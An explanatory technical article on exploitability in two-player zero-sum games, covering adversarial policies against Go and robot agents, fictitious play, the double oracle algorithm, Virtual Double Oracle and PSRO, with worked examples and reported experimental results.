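# Exploiter agents and league training: how far they remove the weaknesses that self-play leaves

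## Why self-play leaves weaknesses, and how exploitability is measured

In self-play, a computer program, or agent, learns a competitive game by repeatedly playing against its own current version, which improves as it learns. Self-play has produced programs that play Go and chess far better than any human, but some of them also have surprising weaknesses. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, lost 97% of its games to an opponent that human amateurs can beat, as Tseng, McLean and colleagues recount in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

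An opponent of this sort is called an exploiter. It is trained to beat one particular agent or group of agents, regardless of how it plays against anyone else. Researchers who attack a finished agent usually call the exploiter the adversary and the frozen agent the victim. Developers can also include exploiters in training to expose the agent's weaknesses early, so that it learns to cover them. AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program that DeepMind presented in 2019, trained this way in a "league" of agents with different roles. Ratings and win rates against ordinary opponents don't show whether such training makes an agent harder to beat. That depends on how the agent does against the worst opponent it could face, which exploitability measures.

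### Best responses, equilibrium and exploitability

A two-player game is zero-sum when whatever one player wins, the other loses. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a win scores 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. A strategy can be a single move or a mixture, such as playing rock half the time and paper the other half. The best response to a strategy is whatever scores highest against it. If a player always chooses rock, the best response is paper, which earns 1 point a game.

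A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. In rock-paper-scissors both players choose each move a third of the time, and then every reply earns 0 on average. In two-player zero-sum games an equilibrium strategy carries a guarantee. It secures at least a fixed average result, called the value of the game, whoever sits opposite:

v = max over π₁ of min over π₂ of u₁(π₁, π₂)

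Here π₁ and π₂ are the two players' strategies and u₁ is the first player's average score. The value of rock-paper-scissors is 0. The guarantee limits a player's average losses but doesn't ensure that the player takes advantage of a weak opponent. For example, a player who chooses among the three moves at random with equal probability only breaks even on average against an opponent who always plays rock.

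Exploitability is how far a player falls below the value of the game against a best response. Suppose someone plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. The possible replies earn the following:

| Reply | Against rock (50%) | Against paper (30%) | Against scissors (20%) | Average per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −0.3 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Paper | +0.5 | 0 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Scissors | −0.5 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.2 |

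Paper is the best response and earns an average of 0.3 per game, so the mixture's exploitability is 0.3. An exploitability of zero means no opponent, however well informed, can average more than the value of the game.

Papers report exploitability in two common ways, and *Approximate Exploitability*, a 2022 DeepMind paper by Timbers, Bard and colleagues, defines both. The first, NashConv, adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response. The second divides that sum by the number of players. If both players use the mixture in the table, NashConv is 0.6 and the average is 0.3.

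### Self-play and the cycle

Suppose self-play starts from an agent that always plays rock. The next version learns to beat it by playing paper. The third plays scissors, and the fourth plays rock again. Each version beats its predecessor, so a graph of recent results would show steady success, but exploitability would stay at 1, the worst possible value.

Self-play relies on the assumption that a version which beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones, as Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*. This holds in a transitive game, where each strategy has a single level of strength and the stronger one wins. Elo ratings rest on the same idea, since they predict a player's chance of winning from the difference between the two players' ratings. In transitive games, self-play has an advantage over practice against a fixed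 opponent because it keeps the opponent at the right level, whereas an agent that already wins nearly every game gets almost no signal about how to improve. But Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part, where the assumption fails because each strategy's wins and losses across all opponents cancel out. Few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic. Strategic cycles are common where players move at the same time or hide information from each other, as in poker and StarCraft.

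Fictitious play is the oldest remedy for this cycling. The agent responds to the average of everything played so far, rather than to the latest version. If it starts with rock and breaks ties by changing its move, its first ten moves are rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, scissors, rock, rock, rock, paper. The agent still cycles, but more slowly. Over those ten moves it has played 40% rock, 30% paper and 30% scissors, and the best reply to that mixture earns only 0.1 per game. The average approaches equilibrium, but the latest move never does. For a neural network, the safe strategy is therefore a mixture of many saved versions, and a developer who deploys only the last one loses the guarantee.

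Brown devised fictitious play in 1949 to compute equilibria, and Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that its average payoffs converge to the value of the game in two-player zero-sum games, according to the lecture notes *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018). In 1964 Lloyd Shapley showed that this guarantee does not extend to non-zero-sum games by finding a variation on rock-paper-scissors in which fictitious play never reaches equilibrium.

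In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the average's distance from equilibrium after t steps shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/2), so that a hundred times as many steps would cut it by a factor of ten. This holds for some games, including a generalised rock-paper-scissors listed in the survey of results in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026), but not in general. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025) gives a game with ten moves per player in which the rate is no better than t^(−1/3). In November 2026 Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono showed in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* that the exponent can be arbitrarily close to zero. For every whole number k from 2 upwards, they build a game, starting from rock-paper-scissors, with (k+1)² − 5 moves per player and a rate of exactly t^(−1/k). With k = 5, each player has only 31 moves, and a tenfold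 improvement takes 100,000 times as many steps. These games are designed to be slow, and nobody has shown that Go or StarCraft behaves like them. Still, a proof that averaging converges gives little indication of how close it will get to equilibrium in a practical number of steps.

### Missing opponents and replies that the network cannot learn

Cycling is one of several reasons why an agent may have a weakness. Czempin and Gleave (2022) point out in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* that even in a transitive game, learning can get stuck in a local minimum, or the network may be unable to represent the best policy. When judging remedies, it is useful to distinguish three failures: cycling, opponents that training never produced, and replies that the network fails to learn or represent.

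Self-play can miss some styles of play because the opponent changes in small steps, and each step has to improve its results against the current agent. A style that becomes effective only after many unhelpful steps may never appear, and the agent then has no experience of the positions it leads to. The two copies can even reach a local equilibrium, where no small change helps either of them although a very different strategy would beat both.

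In the third failure, which is harder to identify from outside, the network meets an opponent in training, perhaps thousands of times, but still does not learn a reply that works in general. Tseng and colleagues report that leading Go programs do not properly represent a certain ring-like arrangement of stones, even after training on many examples of it, although amateurs learn to handle it easily. They suspect that self-play is the cause, because an opponent identical in strength and reasoning gives the network little reason to explore. The failures can therefore reinforce each other. A network that met too few kinds of opponent early on may settle on a shortcut, which later examples correct in particular cases but do not replace.

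Training against more varied opponents directly addresses cycling and the absence of some kinds of opponent from self-play. An agent that must keep beating old versions isn't rewarded for forgetting how to beat them, and a newly trained exploiter can play in ways that self-play would never have reached. Variety only partly helps when the network fails to learn or represent the right reply, because the network still has to learn that reply from the extra examples.

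### The simulated robots

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) introduced this kind of attack on agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn from reward by trial and error. The victims were simulated robots that played games such as sumo wrestling and penalty shootouts. An earlier team had trained them for between 680 million and 1,360 million timesteps against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents. This method is closer to fictitious play than to plain self-play, so the victims had some protection against cycling.

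The attackers froze each victim and trained an adversary against it from scratch, treating the victim as part of the environment. They rewarded the adversary for winning and had no access to the victim's weights. Each adversary trained for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% of the victim's own training. Each run took about eight hours on four processor cores.

In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker and cross a line. A normal blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games. The adversary stopped it in 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position while the runner lost its balance and fell, often untouched. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so strange behavior alone does not explain the adversary's success. The clearest evidence that the adversary won through what the runner saw came from hiding the opponent's position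 from the runner. The runner then did worse against the normal blocker, which won 78% of games, but beat the adversary in 99%.

The attack had limits. In sumo a wrestler that falls loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim usually fell over while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than the best ordinary opponents won. It did much worse against four-legged robots, whose bodies give the adversary fewer joints to manipulate.

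To defend the runner, Gleave and colleagues then trained it further against its adversary, whose win rate fell to about 10%. But the runner also lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. Even when they mixed normal games back into the training, the normal blocker won 57% of the time, up from just under half. They then trained a new adversary against the retrained runner. It won at least as often as the first had, this time by lying down and tripping the runner.

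Of the three failures, missing opponents fits these results best. The network could learn to beat the first adversary after meeting it, and could beat it even when it could not see the adversary, so the problem was probably not that the network couldn't represent the right reply. Training had never produced a blocker that lies on the floor. The second adversary shows why one round of repair leaves so much unresolved, since each round supplies one missing opponent and nobody knows how many remain. Gleave and colleagues proposed a variant of population training in which new agents constantly join the pool of opponents.

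### Measuring exploitability in games too large to solve

Computing a best response in rock-paper-scissors takes three lines of arithmetic, but in larger games an exact computation can require a pass through the entire game tree. Timbers and colleagues note that researchers have done this for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has roughly 10^14 decision points, whereas Go has approximately 10^170.

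When the best response can't be computed exactly, it can be learned. Approximate exploitability is measured by training an opponent against a frozen copy of the agent and recording how well the opponent does. Because the frozen agent doesn't change, the opponent faces an ordinary single-player learning problem, which any standard method can handle. Timbers and colleagues built a general version that combines a neural network with tree search. At each decision, the program uses the frozen agent's known strategy to work out how likely that agent is to hold each possible hidden hand. It samples a hand, plays the position forward with the frozen agent choosing its own moves, and uses the outcomes both to pick a move and to train the network. In seven small games where they could compute the true answer, the method recovered between 94.9% and 99.9% of the exploitability of a rough equilibrium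 strategy. Each experiment used about 132 of Google's specialised AI chips.

Whatever the method, measured exploitability is only a lower bound. The agent is at least as weak as the trained opponent's wins show, but a better opponent might exploit it more, even if the trained one loses. Timbers and colleagues tested two Go agents of the AlphaZero type (DeepMind's design, which combines self-play with search) that differed only in how they learned to evaluate positions. In direct play, the first agent won 23% of games against the second. The trained opponent, however, beat the first agent in about 20% of games and the second in about 40%, and the paper concludes that the first was less exploitable.

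That conclusion needs some care, because a copy of either agent would win half its games against the original. An attacker that wins 20% or 40% is therefore far from a best response, and neither figure gives a useful bound on exploitability. The figures show only which agent was harder for this method to attack. The researchers then started the attacker's training against an easier agent, which examined a single position by search before each move, and raised the number in stages to 800. With only this change in training, the attacker's win rate against the same agents rose to around 90%. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, that puts exploitability at 0.8 or more.

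In poker, the learned opponent won 1.259 big blinds (the larger forced bet) per hand against a reconstruction of Slumbot, a strong program for no-limit hold'em. An older, hand-built method, which its designers had restricted to checking and calling in the first two betting rounds, had won 4.020 big blinds per hand against the original program. The two tests do not match exactly, but a gap of that size suggests that the learned opponent missed most of the weakness.

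### Cheaper substitutes and what they miss

Training a new opponent against every agent takes a lot of computation, so many studies report simpler measures. The simplest is the agent's worst win rate against a fixed pool of opponents, which can miss weaknesses that only opponents outside the pool would exploit. Balduzzi and colleagues observe that in a pool with only rock and paper, rock looks like an inferior move, and the cycle appears only when scissors is added. Against a pool of normal, random and motionless blockers, the robot runner's worst result would have been a 47% chance of being stopped, but an opponent existed that stopped it 86% of the time. The worst win rate is least reliable when the pool consists of agents that took part in training, since the agent has already learned to beat them.

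Relative population performance, which Balduzzi and colleagues introduced, compares two whole populations, meaning two sets of saved strategies. Let A be the table of results in which A_ij is the average score of strategy i from population P against strategy j from population Q. Treat the choice of strategy as a game in its own right, and find its equilibrium, in which P's side picks strategy i with probability p_i and Q's side picks j with probability q_j. Then

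v(P, Q) = Σ p_i · A_ij · q_j, summed over all i and j.

A positive number means that P does better when both sides mix their strategies as well as they can. The measure works even when strategies beat each other in a cycle, and adding a strategy never lowers a population's score. But it does not detect weaknesses that both populations share. If P and Q each contain only rock and paper, both sides choose paper and the relative performance is 0, even though scissors would beat either of them every time. The measure also does not show how well a population punishes weak play. The score applies to the whole mixture, and a single network taken from the population may be far easier to beat.

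Other studies measure how much training or computing power a successful attack takes. Czempin and Gleave count how many timesteps an adversary needs before it outperforms the victim. Tseng and colleagues define a more formal measure, the least computing power with which any training method could produce an adversary that beats the agent at a chosen rate. The adversary may not use more computing power per move than the agent does. These measures are useful because a weakness that takes a data centre to find matters less than one that can be found in an afternoon. However, the formal measure doesn't capture weaknesses beyond the chosen win rate. Nobody can try every training method either, so a study can only give an upper bound on the computing power required, and a better attack may need far less. A poor attacker therefore makes exploitability look too low and the computing power needed for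 an attack look too high.

Tseng and colleagues also measure the computing power needed for an attack as a fraction of that used to train the victim. For an adversary that wins half its games, this fraction need not exceed 1, because an attacker could repeat the victim's training to get an equally strong player. For the 2019 robot runner, the fraction was below 0.03 when measured in timesteps.

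## The double oracle: solving a game by adding best responses

Fictitious play keeps every past move and gives each one equal weight, however poor it was. The double oracle algorithm also keeps old strategies, but in every round it calculates how often to play each of them. McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003) introduced it in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* for a problem in robot navigation. A robot chooses a path across a mapped building, and an opponent chooses where to put sensors that the robot cannot detect. The robot tries to minimise the distance it travels plus a penalty for every stretch in view of a sensor. If the robot always took the same path, the opponent would watch that path, so both sides have to randomise.

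A table of every path against every sensor placement would be far too large to write down. But if the robot knew how likely each placement was, a standard shortest-path program could quickly find its best path. In this literature, an oracle is any procedure that returns a best response to a fixed opponent. The algorithm is called double oracle because it uses one for each player.

### The algorithm and why it can stop

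Each player starts with a single arbitrary strategy. These two small sets define a restricted game, which is the full game with every other strategy forbidden. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. Solve the restricted game exactly, for example by linear programming. This gives an equilibrium mixture p for the first player and q for the second.
2. Search the full game for the first player's best response to q. Its average score against q is an upper bound on v, the value of the full game.
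3. Search the full game for the second player's best response to p. The first player's average score with p against this response is a lower bound on v.
4. If both best responses are already in the restricted sets, stop. Otherwise add the new ones and return to step 1.

The lower bound holds because p guarantees the first player at least that score against any opponent, and the upper bound holds because q prevents the first player from averaging more. The gap between the bounds is NashConv, the total the two players could gain by switching to best responses. The algorithm therefore measures the exploitability of its current strategies as it runs, and a user who doesn't need an exact answer can stop once the gap is small enough.

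When the algorithm stops, p and q are an exact Nash equilibrium of the full game. It stops when both players' best responses are already in the restricted sets. Suppose p scores w against q. Since p and q are an equilibrium of the restricted game, no strategy in the first player's restricted set scores more than w against q. That set contains the first player's best response from the full game, so no strategy in the full game scores more than w either. The same argument applies to the second player, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The algorithm must eventually stop, because every round after which it continues adds at least one new strategy and the game has a finite number of them.

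This argument needs exact best responses. *Online Double Oracle* (Dinh, Yang and colleagues, 2021) proves that if the oracle only comes within ε of the best score, the algorithm ends at a pair of mixtures from which neither player can gain more than ε. The guarantee is useful only when ε is known, and it usually isn't known for a best response learned by a neural network.

### Rock-paper-scissors with a useless fourth move

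Suppose rock-paper-scissors has a fourth move that loses to the other three and ties with itself. Both players start with rock.

| Round | Moves in the restricted game | Its equilibrium | Best response from all four moves | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Always rock | Paper, earning 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors, earning 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | Each a third of the time | Nothing earns more than 0 | 0 |

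In the second round both players choose paper, because it beats rock and nothing in the restricted game beats it. In the third round, rock, paper and scissors all average 0 against the equilibrium mixture and the fourth move averages −1, so the algorithm stops without adding the fourth move. From the same start, self-play would cycle forever and fictitious play would only approach the equilibrium.

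Exploitability did not improve in the second round, and it can even get worse between rounds. If scissors earned 2 points for beating paper, exploitability would be 1 after the first round, 2 after the second and 0 after the third. Stopping after two rounds would then give a worse strategy than stopping after one. Keeping the mixture with the best guaranteed score so far avoids this, but it also depends on exact best responses, because a weak mixture looks safe if the oracle misses the strongest reply.

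### How many rounds it takes

McMahan and colleagues tested the algorithm on seven versions of their navigation problem, with 2,430 to 60,794 grid cells and 16 to 328 sensor placements. It finished in 14 to 47 rounds. On a grid of 15,255 cells with 92 placements, it took 18.3 seconds, while solving the whole problem as one linear program took 8,713 seconds. Some of that gap arose because the linear-programming software ran short of memory. On the smallest grid, where memory was not an issue, the algorithm took 1.9 seconds and the linear program 56.8. Finding the robot's best responses took at least 90% of the algorithm's running time. The running time therefore depends largely on the number of rounds, which matters far more when each best response requires training a neural network rather than running a shortest-path program.

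The guarantee on the number of rounds is weak. *CAP-DO* (2026), a paper about choosing better starting sets, states that the algorithm can expand the restricted game at most as many times as there are strategies missing from the two starting sets. This bound allows six expansions in the four-move game, which needed only two. In larger games the bound is enormous, because a strategy specifies a choice for every situation. A player who faces 20 yes-or-no decisions has more than a million strategies.

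Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, show that the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the size of a game's description. In one of their games, one player hides a string of k bits and the other tries to guess it. The only equilibrium has both players choosing uniformly among all 2^k strings, so the algorithm cannot stop until it has added every one. But it gets close to equilibrium much sooner. After about 2t rounds the hider has t strings to choose from, and no guesser can be right more than 1/t of the time on average. Two hundred rounds are enough to come within 0.01 of equilibrium, however long the string is.

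Their other example is worse in this respect. Each player names a k-bit number, and the bigger number wins. In equilibrium, both players name the largest number. But if the oracle always returns the smallest number that wins, the players go from 0 to 1 to 2 and so on, for about 2^k rounds. Until the end, each round's strategy loses every game to the next number up, so exploitability stays at its maximum. In the simplest form of this game, an oracle that returned the largest winning number would finish after one expansion. So Zhang and Sandholm state each bound with an assumption about how the algorithm breaks ties.

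Changing how step 1 chooses the mixtures does not remove the worst case. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, consider every rule that chooses a mixture using only the results between strategies already in the restricted game. For any such rule and any number N, they construct a game with N strategies per player in which the algorithm either never reaches equilibrium or has to add every strategy. These games can be easy to solve with more information. In one with 100 strategies and an equilibrium that uses only one, a rule with access to the full table of results would need three rounds instead of 99. Nobody has that table in a large game, but the example shows that best responses to the restricted equilibrium can be strong against that mixture and still bring the population no closer to solving the full game.

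Zhang and Sandholm note that in practice the algorithm typically needs only tens or hundreds of rounds. One reason is that many strategies are never the best response to anything the opponent would sensibly do. McMahan and colleagues give the example of paths that contain loops or lead far out of the robot's way. In *The Hidden Game Problem*, Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025) study an extreme case in which every strategy in some small, unknown set has a higher payoff than every strategy outside it, whatever the opponent does. A best response then always comes from the small set, so the number of strategies the double oracle can add depends on the size of that set, not the size of the game.

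Equilibria also tend to use few strategies. Dinh and colleagues examined 15 games with between 56 and 1,933 strategies each, and no equilibrium used more than 27. A table of results between 888 AlphaStar strategies had an equilibrium that used three. This is encouraging, but a small equilibrium doesn't guarantee that the algorithm finishes quickly. The equilibrium of the bigger-number game uses only one strategy, and the algorithm can still take exponentially long to find it. Equilibria are also larger in symmetric games with random payoffs, where they use about half of all the strategies on average.

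### The online double oracle

Each round of the original algorithm solves a restricted game exactly and then discards the solution. The online double oracle of Dinh and colleagues replaces the exact solution with a running adjustment known as multiplicative weights. Each player keeps a weight for every strategy found so far and plays each one with probability proportional to its weight. After every step, the player updates the weight of each strategy s:

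new weight = old weight × exp(−η × loss of s against the opponent's latest mixture)

The learning rate η controls how much a single result changes the weights. Strategies that would have done well gain weight, and the others lose it. Each player also searches the full game for a best response to the opponent's average play since the last addition. If the response is new, the player adds it, makes all the weights equal again and starts a new average. The final answer is each player's average play over the whole run.

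If k is the number of strategies in the larger population at the end and T is the number of steps, the distance from equilibrium shrinks at the rate O(√(k ln k / T)). In full, with losses between 0 and 1 and final populations of k₁ and k₂ strategies, NashConv is at most

√(k₁ ln k₁ / 2T) + √(k₂ ln k₂ / 2T).

With ten strategies on each side, that comes to 0.068 after 10,000 steps and 0.0068 after a million. The factor of k appears because multiplicative weights restarts whenever a strategy is added. In a stretch of L steps between additions, with i strategies, it does worse than the best single strategy by at most √(L ln i / 2). Summing this over the k stretches gives the bound.

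This rate does not include n, the full number of strategies, which Dinh and colleagues present as the method's main advantage. But multiplicative weights applied to the whole game would have a rate of √(ln n / 2T) for each player, which grows very slowly with n. Even for a game with 10^50 strategies, the online double oracle has the smaller bound only if k is 32 or less. Its real benefit is that each update involves k weights instead of 10^50. In the worst case, though, k can be as large as n. In the paper's tests on random games, k levelled off as the game grew, at a value that depended on how many strategies the equilibrium used, but nobody has proved a general limit.

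Dinh and colleagues report that their online version reached lower exploitability than the ordinary double oracle in almost all of the 15 games. However, they measured computation in multiplicative-weights updates and had the ordinary algorithm use thousands of these to solve each restricted game, which linear programming can do quickly when the game is small. Their poker experiments are better evidence because the comparison is in calls to the best-response oracle, usually the slowest step, and the online version still did better. Unlike an equilibrium strategy, the online version can also exploit a weak opponent, because its weights shift towards whichever strategies are winning.

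### Virtual Double Oracle

The reset after each addition throws away everything the weights have recorded. Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki (2026), in *Virtual Double Oracle*, proposed giving each new strategy the weight it would have earned if it had been in the population from the start. This sounds as though it would require replaying the whole history, but one evaluation is enough. A strategy's average score is linear in the opponent's mixture, so its total score over τ past steps is simply τ times its score against the opponent's average mixture over those steps. The newcomer's weight is therefore

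exp(η × τ × score against the opponent's average so far),

and existing strategies keep the weights they have.

Suppose two existing strategies have weights 2 and 1, and the new strategy's past results would have given it a weight of 3. The player then chooses them with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, so the first remains twice as likely as the second. Resetting the weights would give each strategy a probability of 1/3, which would erase the preference for the first over the second and ignore how well the new strategy would have done.

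Each addition still carries a penalty, because the player could not use the new strategy before finding it. Wang and colleagues measure this penalty as the logarithm of the ratio of the total weight after the addition to the total before. In this example it is ln(6/3), or about 0.69. If the penalties sum to at most a constant times k, then with a suitable learning rate, exploitability within the discovered population shrinks at O(√(k/T)). This condition holds if no new strategy ever receives more than some fixed share of the play below 100%. The penalty is 2.3 for a new strategy that receives 90% of the play and 6.9 for one that receives 99.9%.

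The improvement over the online double oracle is a factor of √(ln k). In Leduc poker, a small card game where the populations reach about 130 strategies, that factor is 2.2, ignoring constants. Wang and colleagues also checked the condition in two poker games and in random matrix games, and the total cost never exceeded 3.96 times the number of strategies. But in the matrix games, the largest ratio of total cost to number of strategies rose from 2.77 with 25 strategies per player to 3.96 with 250, so it could rise further in bigger games.

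More seriously, the bound covers only strategies that the algorithm has found. Like relative population performance, it therefore misses any weakness that both populations share. Full-game exploitability is the sum of what the players could gain with discovered strategies and what more they could gain with undiscovered ones, and the theorem does not bound how fast the second part shrinks. The bound for the online double oracle does cover the full game, because its analysis requires the full game's best response to be in the population already or to join it at once. The newer rate is faster partly because it does not cover the full game.

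The experiments measure exploitability in the full game, after each player has searched for a best response 200 times. For exact best responses, the table gives exploitability averaged over the two players, as a fraction of the largest possible payoff. "Uniform reset" is a version of the online double oracle that responds to the opponent's whole history, so it differs from Virtual Double Oracle only in the weights.

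| Game | Uniform reset | Virtual Double Oracle | Discounted version | Original double oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 0.00186 | 0.00182 | 0.00120 | about 0 |
| Leduc poker | 0.0142 | 0.00969 | 0.00991 | 0.00481 |
| Leduc poker, eight cards | 0.0139 | 0.00780 | 0.00822 | 0.00504 |
| Goofspiel, four cards | 0.172 | 0.130 | 0.113 | 0.0120 |
| Colonel Blotto | 0.0260 | 0.0915 | 0.00861 | about 0 |
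| Liar's Dice, five-sided | 0.333 | 0.249 | 0.248 | 0.104 |

Virtual Double Oracle beat the uniform reset in five of the six games. In the sixth, Colonel Blotto, where players divide coins among battlefields, it was more than three times as exploitable as the uniform reset. As the history grows, the reconstructed weights can put almost all the play on the strategy with the best past record. The discounted version counters this by dividing the exponent by a constant β. With β = 2, the weights 2, 1 and 3 become their square roots, and the new strategy's share falls from 50% to about 42%. A very large β gives the uniform reset.

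The original algorithm from 2003 had the lowest exploitability in every game. This conflicts with the poker results of Dinh and colleagues, although the newer experiments used a slightly different online algorithm, which searched for best responses less often. All six games are small enough for linear programming to solve the restricted games easily, so the online methods give up accuracy to avoid a step that takes little computation. They make more sense when exact solutions are impractical.

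Wang and colleagues also tested inexact best responses, such as reinforcement learning would produce. In one test, they replaced each decision in the response with a random legal move with 10% probability. Virtual Double Oracle did worse than the uniform reset in both Leduc poker (0.0307 against 0.0218) and Goofspiel (0.300 against 0.208), probably because it gave too much weight to early, noisy results. Computing each response against ten sampled opponents instead of the true mixture produced the same ordering. A strong discount of β = 50 beat the uniform reset in both games under both kinds of error. But they chose the discount for each game after seeing the final exploitability, and their theory gives no way to choose it in advance.

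## PSRO: the double oracle with learned strategies

The double oracle needs a procedure that returns a best response, but nobody has an exact one for a game as large as StarCraft. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) used reinforcement learning instead. Their algorithm, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), builds up a population of policies. A policy is a complete rule for playing the game, in this case a neural network that takes in what a player observes and gives a probability for each possible move.

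### The loop and the choice of meta-strategy

Each player starts with one policy that moves at random. PSRO then repeats four steps:

1. Play the policies of the two players against each other many times and record the average scores in a payoff table. After the first round, only pairs that include a new policy need games.
2. Pass the table to a meta-strategy solver. It returns a meta-strategy, which is a probability for each policy in the population.
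3. Train a new network for each player by reinforcement learning. At the start of every training game, draw the opponent at random from the other player's meta-strategy.
4. Add the new networks to the population and return to step 1.

The opponents in step 3 are frozen, as in a test of approximate exploitability. Each round of PSRO in effect trains an exploiter against the current mixture and keeps it as a future opponent.

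The solver in step 2 determines what kind of training this is. Suppose the population holds three saved policies while a fourth is in training. Several older methods then differ only in their weights:

| Method | Saved policy 1 | Saved policy 2 | Saved policy 3 | Policy in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Iterated best response | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fictitious play | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
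| Double oracle | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | 0 |

In the last row, p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the equilibrium of the payoff table. AlphaStar's league later used different rules of this kind for different agents.

Lanctot and colleagues saw problems with both of the last two rows. Fictitious play ignores how good the old policies are. Equilibrium weights are often zero for many policies, so the new network never meets them and may play badly in positions that only they reach. As a compromise, the researchers set a minimum probability of γ/(K+1) for each policy, where K is the number of saved policies. With nine saved policies and γ = 0.4, each one appears in at least 4% of games. Their new solver, projected replicator dynamics, moves weight towards policies that score above average:

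rate of change of x_k = x_k × (score of policy k against the opponent's mixture − average score of the player's own mixture)

Here x_k is the weight of policy k. After each small step, the solver raises any weight that has fallen below the minimum back to it.

### The original experiments

One set of experiments used a parallel version of PSRO called deep cognitive hierarchies (DCH), which fixes the number of levels in advance and trains them all at once, each against a mixture of the levels below. The agents played laser tag on a grid, where each scored a point for hitting the other twice with a light beam. Lanctot and colleagues trained pairs of agents together, repeated the training with different random seeds, and then swapped partners between runs.

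Agents that had only learned side by side scored much lower when they played with agents they hadn't trained with. Their average score fell from 30.44 to 20.03 (34%) on a small map and from 20.15 to 5.71 (72%) on a larger one. With ten DCH levels, the losses were 5.5% on the small map and 15% on the larger one. Most of the benefit on the larger map came from the first few levels: three cut the loss to 25%, and five cut it to 16%.

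These numbers measure overfitting to a training partner, not exploitability, because the unfamiliar agents were not trained to beat the agent being tested. The results are mixed on whether a developer can deploy only the top-level network. It lost 14.7% on the small map, against 5.5% for the full mixture, but lost slightly less than the mixture on the larger map (11.8% against 15%).

In Leduc poker, Lanctot and colleagues could compute NashConv exactly. They trained PSRO for at most 20 rounds, with up to 250,000 games in each. Its NashConv fell faster at first than that of neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), a simpler method that trains one network to imitate the average of its own past best responses. But PSRO then levelled off, and NFSP finished with lower worst-case exploitability. The researchers attribute this to PSRO picking one policy at the start of a game and following it to the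 end, whereas NFSP can learn the right mixture of moves at every point in the game. PSRO earned more against fixed, weaker opponents.

### When the search for an exploit fails

The exact double oracle stops when no strategy in the full game beats the current mixture, which proves that the mixture is an equilibrium. PSRO has no such proof, because when a training run produces no policy that beats the mixture, it can't tell whether none exists or the learner failed to find one. The attacker that Timbers and colleagues trained against Go agents lost most of its games until they changed its training schedule. If PSRO had used the attacker from before that change as its oracle, it would have found no winning reply and could have stopped there.

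The payoff table also contains sampling error. If each entry averages 1,000 games scored 1 or −1, its standard error can be as high as 0.03, so the solver may favour a policy that scored well by chance.

Discarding every response that fails to win would also be a mistake. McAleer, Fox and colleagues (2020) prove in *Pipeline PSRO* that if the population is missing any of a symmetric game's equilibrium strategies, at least one of the missing strategies breaks even or better against the current mixture. A response that only draws may therefore be an equilibrium strategy that the population lacks.

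An exact best-response check would show whether any strategy in the full game can exploit the final mixture. Wang and colleagues note that a restricted equilibrium that passes this check is an equilibrium of the full game, however it was found. But the check is practical only in fairly small games, which is why so much of the evidence on PSRO comes from Leduc poker. In larger games, PSRO can supply the opponents that self-play misses only if its own learner can represent and find them.

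### Training several strategies at once

PSRO has to finish training one set of networks before it can start the next. DCH avoids the wait, but its lower levels keep changing after they have stopped improving, which disturbs every level above. McAleer and colleagues found that DCH almost never converged in random matrix games unless they gradually reduced the learning rate.

Another parallel method, Rectified PSRO by Balduzzi and colleagues, trains each policy only against those it already beats or ties with. McAleer and colleagues show how this can fail by adding a fourth move to rock-paper-scissors that wins 0.4 points against each of the other three. Once the population contains rock, paper and scissors, the policy that plays rock trains against an equal mixture of rock and scissors. The best reply to that mixture is rock itself, which earns 0.5, more than the fourth move's 0.4. The same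 happens for paper and scissors, so training stops without adding the fourth move. The ordinary double oracle would add it at once, because it beats every mixture of the other three.

Pipeline PSRO also trains several networks in parallel, but freezes them one at a time. The lowest network trains against the equilibrium mixture of the finished policies. Each network above it trains against a mixture of the finished policies and the unfinished ones below it. When the lowest network stops improving, the algorithm freezes it, promotes the next one and starts a new network at the top. The upper networks' opponents keep changing, but training against them gives these networks a head start on basic skills. A network can join the population only from the lowest position, where its opponents are fixed, so the method keeps the double oracle's guarantee if best responses are exact.

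In Leduc poker with three parallel workers, Pipeline PSRO reached an exploitability of 0.4, averaged over the players, almost twice as fast as a simple alternative that trained every worker against the same mixture. DCH and Rectified PSRO never reached low exploitability. McAleer and colleagues then tried Barrage Stratego, a board game with eight hidden pieces per side and a game tree of about 10^50. They tested their population against four existing programs, none of which could beat even intermediate human players. After 820,000 games, the population won 71% of the time on average, with win rates from 65% to 81% against the individual programs.

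Exploitability in Barrage Stratego was only an estimate, based on how well each new best response did in training. The estimate fell over time, but it could have fallen because the population became harder to exploit or because the learner had more trouble with a growing mixture of opponents.

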